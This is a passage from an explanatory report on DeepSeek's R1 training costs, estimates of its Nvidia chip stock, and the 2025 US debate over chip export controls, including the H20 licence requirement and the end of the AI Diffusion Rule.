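| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), per cent | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions), per cent | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty getting access to the model from China. R1's gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers, and small in factual recall. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, which beat R1 on the three tests for which Google gave results.

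### Why R1 cost so much less than V3

DeepSeek did not say in January what R1 had cost to train. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company was hiding a large number of chips. In September 2025, Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper that gave the training cost as $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 itself took 41,000 GPU-hours, and preparing the training examples took 5,000.

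The $294,000 covers only what DeepSeek added to a base model it had already trained. Adding V3's total brings the sum to about $5.9 million. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have written about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of the number in V3's pre-training. It used nearly 4 per cent as many GPU-hours, as one would expect when a model has to write its answers one token at a time. Like V3's total, the $294,000 excludes earlier experiments, some of which DeepSeek ran with a smaller model on A100s.

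If the figure is right, R1 needed only a quarter of V3's cluster for less than 12 days, and the lack of computing details in the January paper was not a sign that DeepSeek was hiding chips. The figure does not show how many chips DeepSeek had for everything else.

### How many chips DeepSeek had

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a 2024 paper by DeepSeek engineers (An, Bi and colleagues), describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s dating from 2021, before the United States restricted that chip. In early 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that its public service ran on up to 278 servers with eight H800s each, or 2,224 chips, some of which may also have been used for training.

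The best-known outside estimate is far higher. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. They counted about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, which leaves some 30,000 that were presumably H20s. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion. They refer readers to SemiAnalysis's commercial model of the industry for the details, so outsiders cannot easily check the count. The fleet was also less powerful than the total suggests, because an H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed. This mixture would equal about 24,500 H100s for training.

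In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told the broadcaster CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which Nvidia could not have sold to China without a licence. heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests that he may have mistaken a count of all Hopper chips for a count of H100s. The matching totals make that likely but do not prove it.

The 10,000 H100s in SemiAnalysis's estimate would still need explaining. They may have been smuggled, but Chinese companies could lawfully rent H100s abroad, and Patel and colleagues thought the fleet was partly spread over different places. Before the October 2023 rule, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could also buy H100s in many countries. US officials, too, suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without authorisation, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

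Nvidia replied, also in The Decoder, that the H800s used for R1 had reached DeepSeek before the restrictions took effect. That reply covers 512 chips and does not cover any H100s. DeepSeek gave few public answers, and CTV News reports that the company and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely disappeared from public view after January. In its papers, DeepSeek consistently names the H800 as the chip behind V3 and R1. That is credible for V3's final run, given the effort DeepSeek put into coping with slow links inside each server. The papers do not give a full inventory of its chips, so they cannot rule out the use of H100s for research.

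### Nvidia's one-day fall

Investors reacted on Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release and a month after DeepSeek published V3's training cost. Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86 per cent, cutting its market value by $589 billion, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). This was the largest one-day loss of market value for any company. The Edge Singapore puts the previous record, also Nvidia's, at about $279 billion in September 2024.

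Investors feared that if good models needed so few chips, AI companies had been planning to buy too many. The $5.6 million figure was weak evidence for that because it left out most of DeepSeek's spending. Patel and colleagues argued that cheaper models would increase demand, and they reported that H100 prices were already rising. Nvidia praised R1 as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling". This means letting a model reason for longer to get better answers, which takes more computing per answer.

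## January to March 2025: did DeepSeek show the controls failing or working?

R1 set off an argument about export controls that outlasted the fall in Nvidia's shares. Critics said that a Chinese company had almost caught up with the best American models despite two years of controls. Supporters answered that DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before the rules were tight, and that the effects of a chip shortage take years to appear. Some of the most prominent participants had a commercial interest in the debate. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China. Anthropic, whose chief executive defended the controls, is an American AI company that competes with DeepSeek.

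### The case that the controls were failing

*DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, said R1 appeared "contrary to what export controls promised". At about the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match o1. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, DeepSeek's success encouraged people who doubted that competing at the frontier requires huge numbers of advanced chips, a basic assumption of the controls.

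Some critics went further and said the controls had helped China. John Villasenor wrote in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that "scarcity fosters innovation." American companies could improve a model by adding chips, so they had less reason to use each one well. Villasenor expected China to eventually make leading chips of its own and have the efficient methods as well. (Brookings receives money from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, all large buyers of AI chips, and says that donors do not influence its findings.) The law professor Angela Zhang (2025) also thought the restrictions had "the opposite effect" to the one intended. The economist Tyler Cowen had made a more careful version of the point before R1 came out, in *China’s DeepSeek Shows Why Trump’s Trade War Will Be Hard to Win* (2025). He wrote that US policy had hampered China's use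 of the best chips but had sped up work on AI that does not need them, and he left open whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

DeepSeek's own history partly supports this argument. Its engineers developed DualPipe largely to cope with the H800's slow links. Latent attention, which saves memory on any chip, seems to have had a different origin. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that a young researcher had reviewed existing designs and simply thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work. But he also said that DeepSeek studied new designs to get more out of "limited resources", so scarcity was probably one of several motives.

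Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put more weight on lost sales. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, whose revenue then pays for better chips. When CNBC (2025) asked him on 26 February 2025 whether the controls worked, he said it was "hard to tell". He said China's share of Nvidia's revenue had halved since the controls began, and that Huawei and others competed hard. By May, a month after the government restricted the H20, he was calling the controls "a failure". He told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years, according to Axios (2025).

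Nvidia's sales to China rose in dollars, however, from a little over $9 billion in the year to October 2023 to $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Gregory Allen gives these figures in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a CSIS report of March 2025 that favours the controls. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew even faster. Nvidia could also sell every AI chip that TSMC was able to make, so a chip withheld from China went to another customer, usually an American one. The controls therefore cannot have cost Nvidia much money for research up to that point.

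That does not answer the other half of Huang's argument, that the controls sent customers to Huawei. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025), a study for a think tank that opposes broad controls, modelled a complete end to American chip sales to China. American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and mainland Chinese companies would gain about $9 billion (12 per cent) of that. Most of the rest would go to South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. But the model covers all kinds of chips, and in AI chips Huawei is the most obvious replacement for Nvidia. By May 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek, *Jensen Huang*, 2026).

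### The case that the controls were working

Supporters of the controls blamed DeepSeek's success on a mistake in the 2022 rule that BIS had since corrected. According to Allen's account for CSIS, officials expected Chinese companies to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the limits. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Each chip contains tiny electrical fuses that let the factory switch off a defective part and sell the rest. Nvidia blew some of these fuses on the A100 to slow its links to other chips, which produced the A800 almost at once. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the rule until October 2023.

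A faster correction would have made V3 harder to train. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim point out in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) that DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which are about 6.7 times slower at arithmetic than H100s. V3's pre-training would then have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same 54 days. DeepSeek would have had to build and run a much bigger cluster, but this might have been possible, since the estimate by Patel and colleagues implies that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 30,000 H20s by early 2025.

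Heim and the policy researcher Sihao Huang also wrote in January 2025 that the restrictions "haven't yet had time to bite", because serious limits on AI chips had begun only in October 2023. Chinese companies were still using data centres they had filled earlier with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. They expected the shortage to show when the Chinese companies needed to expand or replace their equipment.

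This is plausible, since data centres use chips for years and the 2023 rule was only 15 months old when R1 came out. But supporters could use the same argument to explain away a good Chinese model at any date, unless they say when the shortage should appear. Heim and Huang don't give a date, but they say the controls will significantly affect China's ability to build the next generation of models if those models need 100,000 chips for training.

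Supporters of the controls often quoted Liang. Asked in a July 2024 interview whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he replied that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that the controls affected DeepSeek, because Liang decided what the company bought and was speaking six months before the argument over R1 began. It does not show how large the effect was.

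Liang also said that China's best developers needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. In ChinaTalk's translation, he attributes this to their methods, with a factor of two coming from model design and training and another factor of two from how efficiently they use data. DeepSeek was trying to close both gaps, and better chips would not have closed either. Allen misreads the remark as describing the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, and Heim and Huang misread it as an admission that DeepSeek had a quarter of the computing power it needed.

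According to minutes of a 2026 meeting, Liang later made a much stronger claim, that all the differences between China and the United States in talent, models and applications come from computing power. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* notes that neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. The minutes also mention that China invests less money in AI, and DeepSeek had by then raised more than $7 billion from outside investors, so it no longer needed only chips.

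### Whom does efficiency help?

Both sides agreed that DeepSeek had made training cheaper. Heim and Huang distinguish two results of such progress. The "access effect" lets a developer with few chips reach a level of ability that used to require many, while the "performance effect" lets a developer with many chips use the same methods to build something better. If a new method doubles what each chip achieves, a cluster of 200,000 chips is still 100 times as powerful as one of 2,000. DeepSeek had published its methods in detail, so American companies were free to use them.

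The access effect matters more if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as the level needed to help with a particular weapon. In that case, efficient methods weaken the controls even if the United States stays ahead. The performance effect matters more to those who want the largest possible lead. Heim and Huang also expect a chip shortage to hinder mass surveillance more than it hinders a single user, because surveillance requires running models on a vast scale.

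Lin and Heim cited the performance effect to dispute the claim that scarcity had helped China. If having fewer chips led to better ideas, they wrote, small companies would lead the field instead of those that had spent over $500 million on chips. That goes a little too far, because scarcity could make a company more efficient without putting it in the lead. They argued more persuasively that developers find efficient methods by running many experiments, and that a chip shortage limits how many they can run. DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s from before the controls.

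CSIS's Allen adds that High-Flyer had concentrated on efficient computing before the United States restricted any AI chips. He thinks that without the controls, China might already have overtaken the United States in AI, though nobody can check that directly. Not all of RAND's researchers agreed with Lin and Heim. According to a RAND newsletter, their colleagues Carter Price and Brien Alkire thought the limits on chips had pushed companies like DeepSeek to optimise. The analyses on Lin and Heim's side are less independent than they look, because Heim co-wrote two of them and commented on drafts of Allen's.

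### Dario Amodei's essay

The best-known defence of the controls came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for stronger ones a few weeks before R1's release. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published at the end of January, argued that R1 made the controls more important. Amodei wrote that he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. However, limits on their chips would still help his company.

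Amodei begins with scaling, meaning that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent.

Better methods then shift the whole curve. If a discovery doubles efficiency, the 40 per cent model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei guesses that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Figures in the RAND commentary lead to the same rate. Better algorithms halve the computing needed every eight months, and better hardware doubles the performance available for a given price every two years:

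2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) ≈ 2.83 × 1.41 ≈ 4

According to Amodei, a more capable model is worth so much to companies that they put the savings into building one instead of buying fewer chips.

His third point concerns reinforcement learning, the method that turned V3 into R1. Developers had spent so little on it that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought large gains. So for a short time, any company with a good base model could produce something like o1. Amodei expected this to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on reinforcement learning.

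He considered V3 the more impressive of DeepSeek's two models, and put it close to American models "7-10 months older". Anthropic had trained its Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier for what he called "a few $10M's", and it was still better at practical programming. A year of normal progress should make such a model four times cheaper. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so he expected it to cost an eighth as much:

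$5.6 million × 8 ≈ $45 million

If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $45 million or less, V3 was no cheaper than the trend would predict. DeepSeek's chips were arguably no better than those American companies already had a year earlier, so perhaps only progress in algorithms should count. That would lower the expected saving from eightfold to about 5.7-fold, and the threshold to $32 million. Both amounts fit "a few $10M's". V3 was therefore close to the trend and perhaps slightly ahead of it, although only Anthropic knows what its model cost, and the factor of two is Amodei's judgment.

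Amodei's argument is a good answer to anyone who thought DeepSeek had made large clusters unnecessary, but it is weaker as evidence that the controls had worked. A lag of seven to ten months supports that claim only if the lag would have been shorter without the controls, and Amodei does not estimate how long it would have been.

He also wrote, based on the reported total of 50,000 Hopper chips, that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies. If so, scarcity cannot explain its innovations, but the controls had not held it back much either. That is hard to reconcile with Liang's complaint, which other supporters cited as evidence that the controls were working. Both could be true if Liang was thinking of the larger models he wanted to build next.

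The mix of chips is a better measure of the controls' effect. Amodei argues that without the controls, DeepSeek would probably have had only H100s. On the same estimate, its actual fleet had about half the training power of 50,000 H100s. The controls reduced its capacity to run finished models by less, because the H20 has fast memory. Amodei wanted the H20 banned as well.

### Millions of chips

Amodei's main concern was the next two years. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China obtained that many chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might put more of its effort into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. That lead might become permanent,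 because the systems could help build better ones.

Amodei did not think smuggling could close the gap, since $1 billion of trade is far easier to hide than $10 billion. His figures imply a price of about $20,000 a chip, or $20 billion for a million chips. Allen cites reporting on eight smuggling networks that each sold more than $100 million of chips to China. That comes to at least $800 million, or about 40,000 chips at that price. Other networks may have escaped notice, but the known trade was a small fraction of the million chips Amodei had in mind.

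The greater doubt concerned chips made in China. Amodei wrote that they would not compete with American ones "any time soon", and Lin and Heim also thought Huawei was falling further behind. Its Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as its predecessor, while leading companies were tripling performance with each generation. Allen was more worried. Officials told him that TSMC had made more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for shell companies acting for Huawei, in breach of US controls. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, and about three quarters of the chips survived final assembly:

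2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 chips

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could add to this stock. Allen's sources said it aimed to process 50,000 suitable silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025. Each wafer held about 80 of Huawei's dies, but only one in five worked. At that rate, 50,000 wafers would yield 800,000 working dies a month, enough for 300,000 finished chips after losses in assembly. SMIC was unlikely to make that many chips, because Huawei needed the same production lines for phones and other products.

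DeepSeek had reportedly found that a 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance and was unattractive for training. Huawei's software was also unreliable. Allen still expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two, and thought it unrealistic to hope for an American lead longer than that, even with very strict controls. He and Amodei supported the same policy but disagreed about how much it could achieve.

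### Predictions that would separate the two views

A company with good engineers and a large stock of legally bought chips could have produced R1 whether the controls were failing or just slow to take effect. Three later measurements would be better evidence of which was true.

| Measure | If the controls were failing | If the controls were working |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the best US models | Stays at several months or shrinks, even as American clusters grow | Grows beyond 7–10 months as American companies install Blackwell chips |
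| Chips for serving users | Chinese companies serve large numbers of people as quickly and cheaply as American ones | Chinese companies limit use, turn customers away or depend on chips abroad |
| Chinese chip output | Huawei's production makes up for the Nvidia chips that China cannot buy | Production grows, but China falls further behind in total computing power |

The lag is the least reliable of the three. A follower can keep it short by copying published methods or by training on a stronger model's answers, both of which take fewer chips than the original work. Leading American companies also keep some of their best models private, so outsiders may underestimate the lag. Dean Ball (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular test score. He thought their real purpose was to deny China the computing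 power to use AI across its economy and armed forces.

That makes the supply of chips for serving users a better test. Heim and Huang say that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their computing to serve users. When R1 became popular, DeepSeek suffered outages and temporarily stopped accepting new users. The company blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a chip shortage was much more likely. He also reports that a chip shortage forced OpenAI to limit the use of a new model. Outages in China are therefore evidence that the controls worked only if they are worse or last longer than those in the United States.

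Both sides expected Huawei to make more chips, so a rising number of Ascends would prove little about whether the controls were working. One would have to compare their combined computing power with that of the chips American companies were adding. Huang told CNBC that Nvidia's newest system produced tokens about 60 times as fast as what it could sell in China. He was promoting that system, but the figure undercuts his later claim that the controls had failed.

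Changes in the rules could invalidate all three tests. If the United States allowed more Nvidia chips into China, a short lag would no longer show that controls could not work.

### The objection about racing

Other critics objected to treating AI as a contest that one country must win. The Internet Governance Project (2025) rejected talk of an "AI war" and complained that Washington had not considered whether cheaper competitors might be good for the economy. 404 Media criticised Amodei for presenting a choice between domination by an American AI and by a Chinese one. Robert Wright (2025) warned in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* that the restrictions could lead to war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips in question.

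If two governments believe a short lead in AI could become permanent, each has a reason to skip safety tests that would delay it by months and to withhold what it learns about dangerous failures. Amodei's prediction of a lasting American advantage gives Chinese officials such a reason. The Atlantic Council adds that a focus on security and computing power leaves little room to discuss the trade-offs in governing AI, and that this focus suits companies that want to build more data centres.

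Amodei replies that the controls should prevent Chinese military dominance without denying China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. He does not explain how limits on general-purpose chips could prevent that dominance without also denying China some of those benefits. Supporters can also point out that the contest predates the controls, since China's 2017 AI strategy, which Allen quotes, already aimed for major breakthroughs by 2025.

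Another reply is that only a country with a comfortable lead can delay a model that seems unsafe without risking that lead. This depends on the country being willing to delay. Heim and Huang wanted to use the time partly to build defences against harmful AI. Allen wrote that the controls had given the United States time "to win the race to AGI", meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. Neither Amodei nor Heim and Huang said under what conditions the United States should use its lead to slow down.

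## April 2025: the ban on the H20

After R1's release, American supporters of the controls focused on the H20, the strongest AI chip that Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence. It had about a seventh of the H100's speed, which kept it just under the 2023 thresholds. But those thresholds did not cover memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement worked as a ban until July, when the government reversed it.

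### Why a slow chip was good at inference

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters and stored data about the earlier text from memory. It does little arithmetic with each number it reads, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. Somala estimates in *Ban the H20* that chips use about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training.

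To generate one token for one user with a dense model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, a chip reads 70 gigabytes and performs about 140 billion operations, two for each parameter. Dividing each chip's memory bandwidth by the first amount and its computing speed by the second gives two upper limits on how many tokens it can generate per second.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes a second | 3.4 | 4.0 |
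| Tokens a second that the bandwidth allows | 49 | 57 |
| Speed, trillion 8-bit operations a second | 1,979 | 296 |
| Tokens a second that the speed allows | 14,100 | 2,100 |

The lower limit sets the speed, so the H20 is about 18 per cent faster, and the H100's extra arithmetic speed does not help. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) gave a similar figure, "over 20%", before the H20 went into mass production. People who wanted the chip banned often repeated that figure as if it applied to all inference.

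The H20's speed advantage shrinks when a chip answers many users at once, as companies usually have it do, because the chip can read the parameters once for the whole group. In this example, the H100 becomes faster when the chips write 44 or more answers at the same time. Long texts shift the balance back towards the H20, because the stored data about earlier text is different for each user and the chip has to read it separately for each one. This data also takes up memory. The H20 has 96 gigabytes and the H100 has 80, so after loading this model, the H20 would have 26 gigabytes left for users' texts and the H100 would have 10.

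R1 and other reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they need more inference for each question and produce longer texts. Inference had also become part of training, since R1 had learned partly from answers that DeepSeek's models wrote. A chip that was good only at inference could therefore help a Chinese company build better models as well as run them. But DeepSeek's models gained less from the H20's memory than most, because latent attention shrinks the stored data. Somala notes that this makes arithmetic speed more important for short and medium-length texts.

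### The orders, the letters and the dinner

Chinese companies rushed to buy H20s to run DeepSeek's models, according to *Nvidia gets a boost from China's DeepSeek ahead of earnings* (Nolan, 2025). They also expected a ban. KrASIA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had begun preparing for one in 2024 and asked Nvidia for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May if possible. In the first three months of 2025, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, according to *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* (Priyanka.G, 2025). At about $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, compared with the roughly one million H20s Nvidia made in all of 2024.

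Members of Congress had been asking for restrictions since 30 January, when the House Select Committee on the CCP published *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025). In it, the committee's senior Republican and Democrat wrote that DeepSeek's model had made extensive use of the H20, although DeepSeek's papers name the H800. Four days later two senators, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Warren and Hawley (2025) argued that computing power was at least as important for running models as for training them, and warned that H20s would help China use AI in its armed forces and for surveillance.

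Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that the government had restrictions on the H20 ready by early April. On Friday 4 April, Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Two unnamed sources told the reporters that the White House then put the plan on hold. One of them said it did so after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. It was unclear whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

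NPR published the story on 9 April, the day the government told Nvidia about the licence requirement. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely, and Nvidia announced it the next day. Warren still believed the plan was on hold when she wrote to Lutnick again on 15 April (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department answered NPR's questions. The White House may have changed its mind within days, or it may have paused only a published rule while BIS prepared a letter to Nvidia.

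### A letter instead of a rule

BIS normally changes export controls by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* (2025), Lennart Heim explains that BIS instead restricted the H20 with an "is informed" letter. In such a letter, BIS tells one company that certain exports risk a forbidden use and now need a licence. The method's speed mattered because BIS was short of staff. Several senior officials had left in February, and Feng and Allyn report that this had slowed work on the H20 restrictions.

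BIS does not have to publish such letters, so the best public account of this one is Nvidia's (2025) securities filing. The requirement covered exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those countries. It applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. This was the first time the government had restricted Nvidia's sales to China because of a processor's memory bandwidth. Fortune (2025) reports that the controls also covered the MI308, made by Nvidia's American competitor AMD, and equivalent chips.

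The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. US rules already restricted exports for that purpose. They define a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a small warehouse. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank that wanted the H20 restricted, worked out how many of the chips would reach that speed:

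200,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 2,700 H20s

IFP used the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia number format that is less precise than ordinary 32-bit. At the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion operations a second, the threshold would be about 4,500 chips. Depending on which speed is used, the buyers of 1.3 million H20s would have had to divide them among roughly 300 to 500 separate clusters to avoid building a supercomputer. IFP thought this unlikely because large clusters are more efficient, although inference can run well on smaller ones.

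IFP also thought Tencent had probably broken the rule already. Tencent mentioned H20s in its instructions for one of its large models, and IFP calculated that training the model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months. This is weaker evidence than the size of the orders, because the instructions covered only a late stage of training. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, much faster chips, would also count as a supercomputer by IFP's method. If IFP read the rule correctly, BIS could have stopped many large sales to China before April 2025 without new legal authority.

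The letter did not change the published thresholds for speed and performance density. A new chip with slightly slower memory and links than the H20 might have fallen outside both the letter and the rule, much as the H800 and H20 had fallen outside earlier limits. IFP therefore wanted BIS to follow the letter with a rule that made memory bandwidth a third measure. A letter is also easy to reverse. Three months later, according to Becher, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume sales.

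### What the ban cost Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and for supplies it had agreed to buy. Its shares fell almost 7 per cent in after-hours trading when it disclosed this, and AMD's fell 7.6 per cent. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse about $1 billion of materials, according to Fortune (2025).

In its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported the effect on sales as well.

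| Nvidia's H20 business | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales from late January until the notice of 9 April | $4.6 billion |
| Sales it could not complete by 27 April | $2.5 billion |
| Sales it expected to lose in the next quarter | $8.0 billion |

These amounts add up to $15.1 billion, so the reports of $16 billion in Chinese orders were probably about right. The two amounts for lost sales come to $10.5 billion, or about 875,000 chips at $12,000 each. Adding the $4.5 billion charge would count some of the loss twice, since Nvidia would have paid for the chips even if it had sold them.

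Nvidia could afford the loss, as its revenue for the quarter was $44.1 billion, 69 per cent more than a year earlier. But the charge reduced its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products) from 71.3 to 61.0 per cent.

In *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, Nvidia complained that it had received no grace period to sell its stock, and said that the H20 had no market outside China. Matthew Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, explained to Fortune that anyone free to buy a better chip would do so. The H200, for example, matches the H100's speed and has faster memory than the H20. Selling H20s cheaply elsewhere might also have taken customers away from Nvidia's better products. The H20 was valuable in China mainly because Chinese companies could not legally import anything better.

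### The arguments for and against the ban

IFP and Warren argued that H20 sales to China also left fewer chips for Americans, because the H20 needs some of the same scarce memory and advanced packaging as better chips. This was a good reason to stop making H20s but a weaker one for blocking sales of those already finished, since Nvidia found a new use for only a small part of its stock and supplies.

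Supporters also pointed out that BIS had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, yet each H20 contained six stacks of it. An order for 1.3 million H20s therefore included about eight million stacks. Huawei could not remove this memory and put it in its own chips, but Chinese companies could still use it for inference.

The ban was less effective because it came late. Chinese companies already had about a million H20s and received several billion dollars' worth more while the US government was deciding. Somala points out that chips remain useful for inference longer than for training, because memory bandwidth improves more slowly than arithmetic speed. A ban on the H20 would therefore take longer to have its full effect than the earlier ban on the H800, and the chips delivered during the delay would remain useful for years.

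Nvidia's main argument was still that restrictions helped Chinese chipmakers, and Huang made it to officials, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, according to Finance Magnates' *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China*. A related argument in the ChinaTalk discussion is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips keep writing software for them, which makes it harder for Huawei to attract customers. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* argues for the sales but acknowledges that few people outside the industry supported them.

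### Could Huawei fill the gap in 2025?

Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 varied by a factor of two. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), which argues for keeping the controls, reports that the Commerce Department said in June that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million dies but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. That shortage helps explain why these estimates are so far below the number of chips suggested by Allen's die figures in March.

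Even the highest of these estimates is less than a third of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had ordered. But Huawei's Ascend 910C does arithmetic about five times as fast as the H20, judging by the comparison with the H200 in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), though its memory bandwidth of 3.2 trillion bytes a second is a fifth lower. The table compares Huawei's possible output with the H20 orders, assuming that Huawei made only 910Cs.

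| Compared with 1.3 million H20s | 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 400,000 Ascend 910Cs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 15% | 30% |
| Total memory bandwidth | 12% | 24% |
| Total arithmetic speed | about 75% | about 150% |

On paper, Huawei could replace most or all of the H20s' arithmetic but no more than a quarter of their memory bandwidth. Both estimates are generous to Huawei, which planned to make three older, single-die 910Bs for every two-die 910C. Its software was also less reliable than Nvidia's, which matters most in long training runs. Even so, the comparison suggests that the ban would hurt Chinese companies much more in serving users than in training models. In a July letter, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese companies mass-produced (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Warns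 Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review*, 2025). The H20 did have the advantage in memory, but not in arithmetic speed.

The shortage also weakens Nvidia's argument, at least for 2025. If Huawei could sell every chip it could make, blocking the H20 could not increase its sales that year by much, except through higher prices. The ban could still help Huawei later, because Chinese companies that expected to be cut off had a reason to adapt their software to Ascend chips, and Huawei could invest knowing it would have buyers. Heim thought the large Chinese cloud companies would buy some Ascend chips even if the United States allowed H20 sales, because they could not predict when US policy would change again.

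## May 2025: the Diffusion Rule is dropped

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as an "interim final rule", a kind that takes effect before the public has commented. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, comments were due by 15 May, the day exporters had to start complying with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. That week, while President Trump toured the Gulf, American companies and officials announced chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) far above the rule's default cap.

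### Lost sales and scarce chips

Nvidia objected in January, while Biden was still in office. Its head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Nvidia argued that the rule would do nothing for security, because it covered technology already found in gaming computers, and that it would weaken American companies abroad. The gaming argument is weak, because the rule exempted gaming cards and targeted clusters of thousands of chips.

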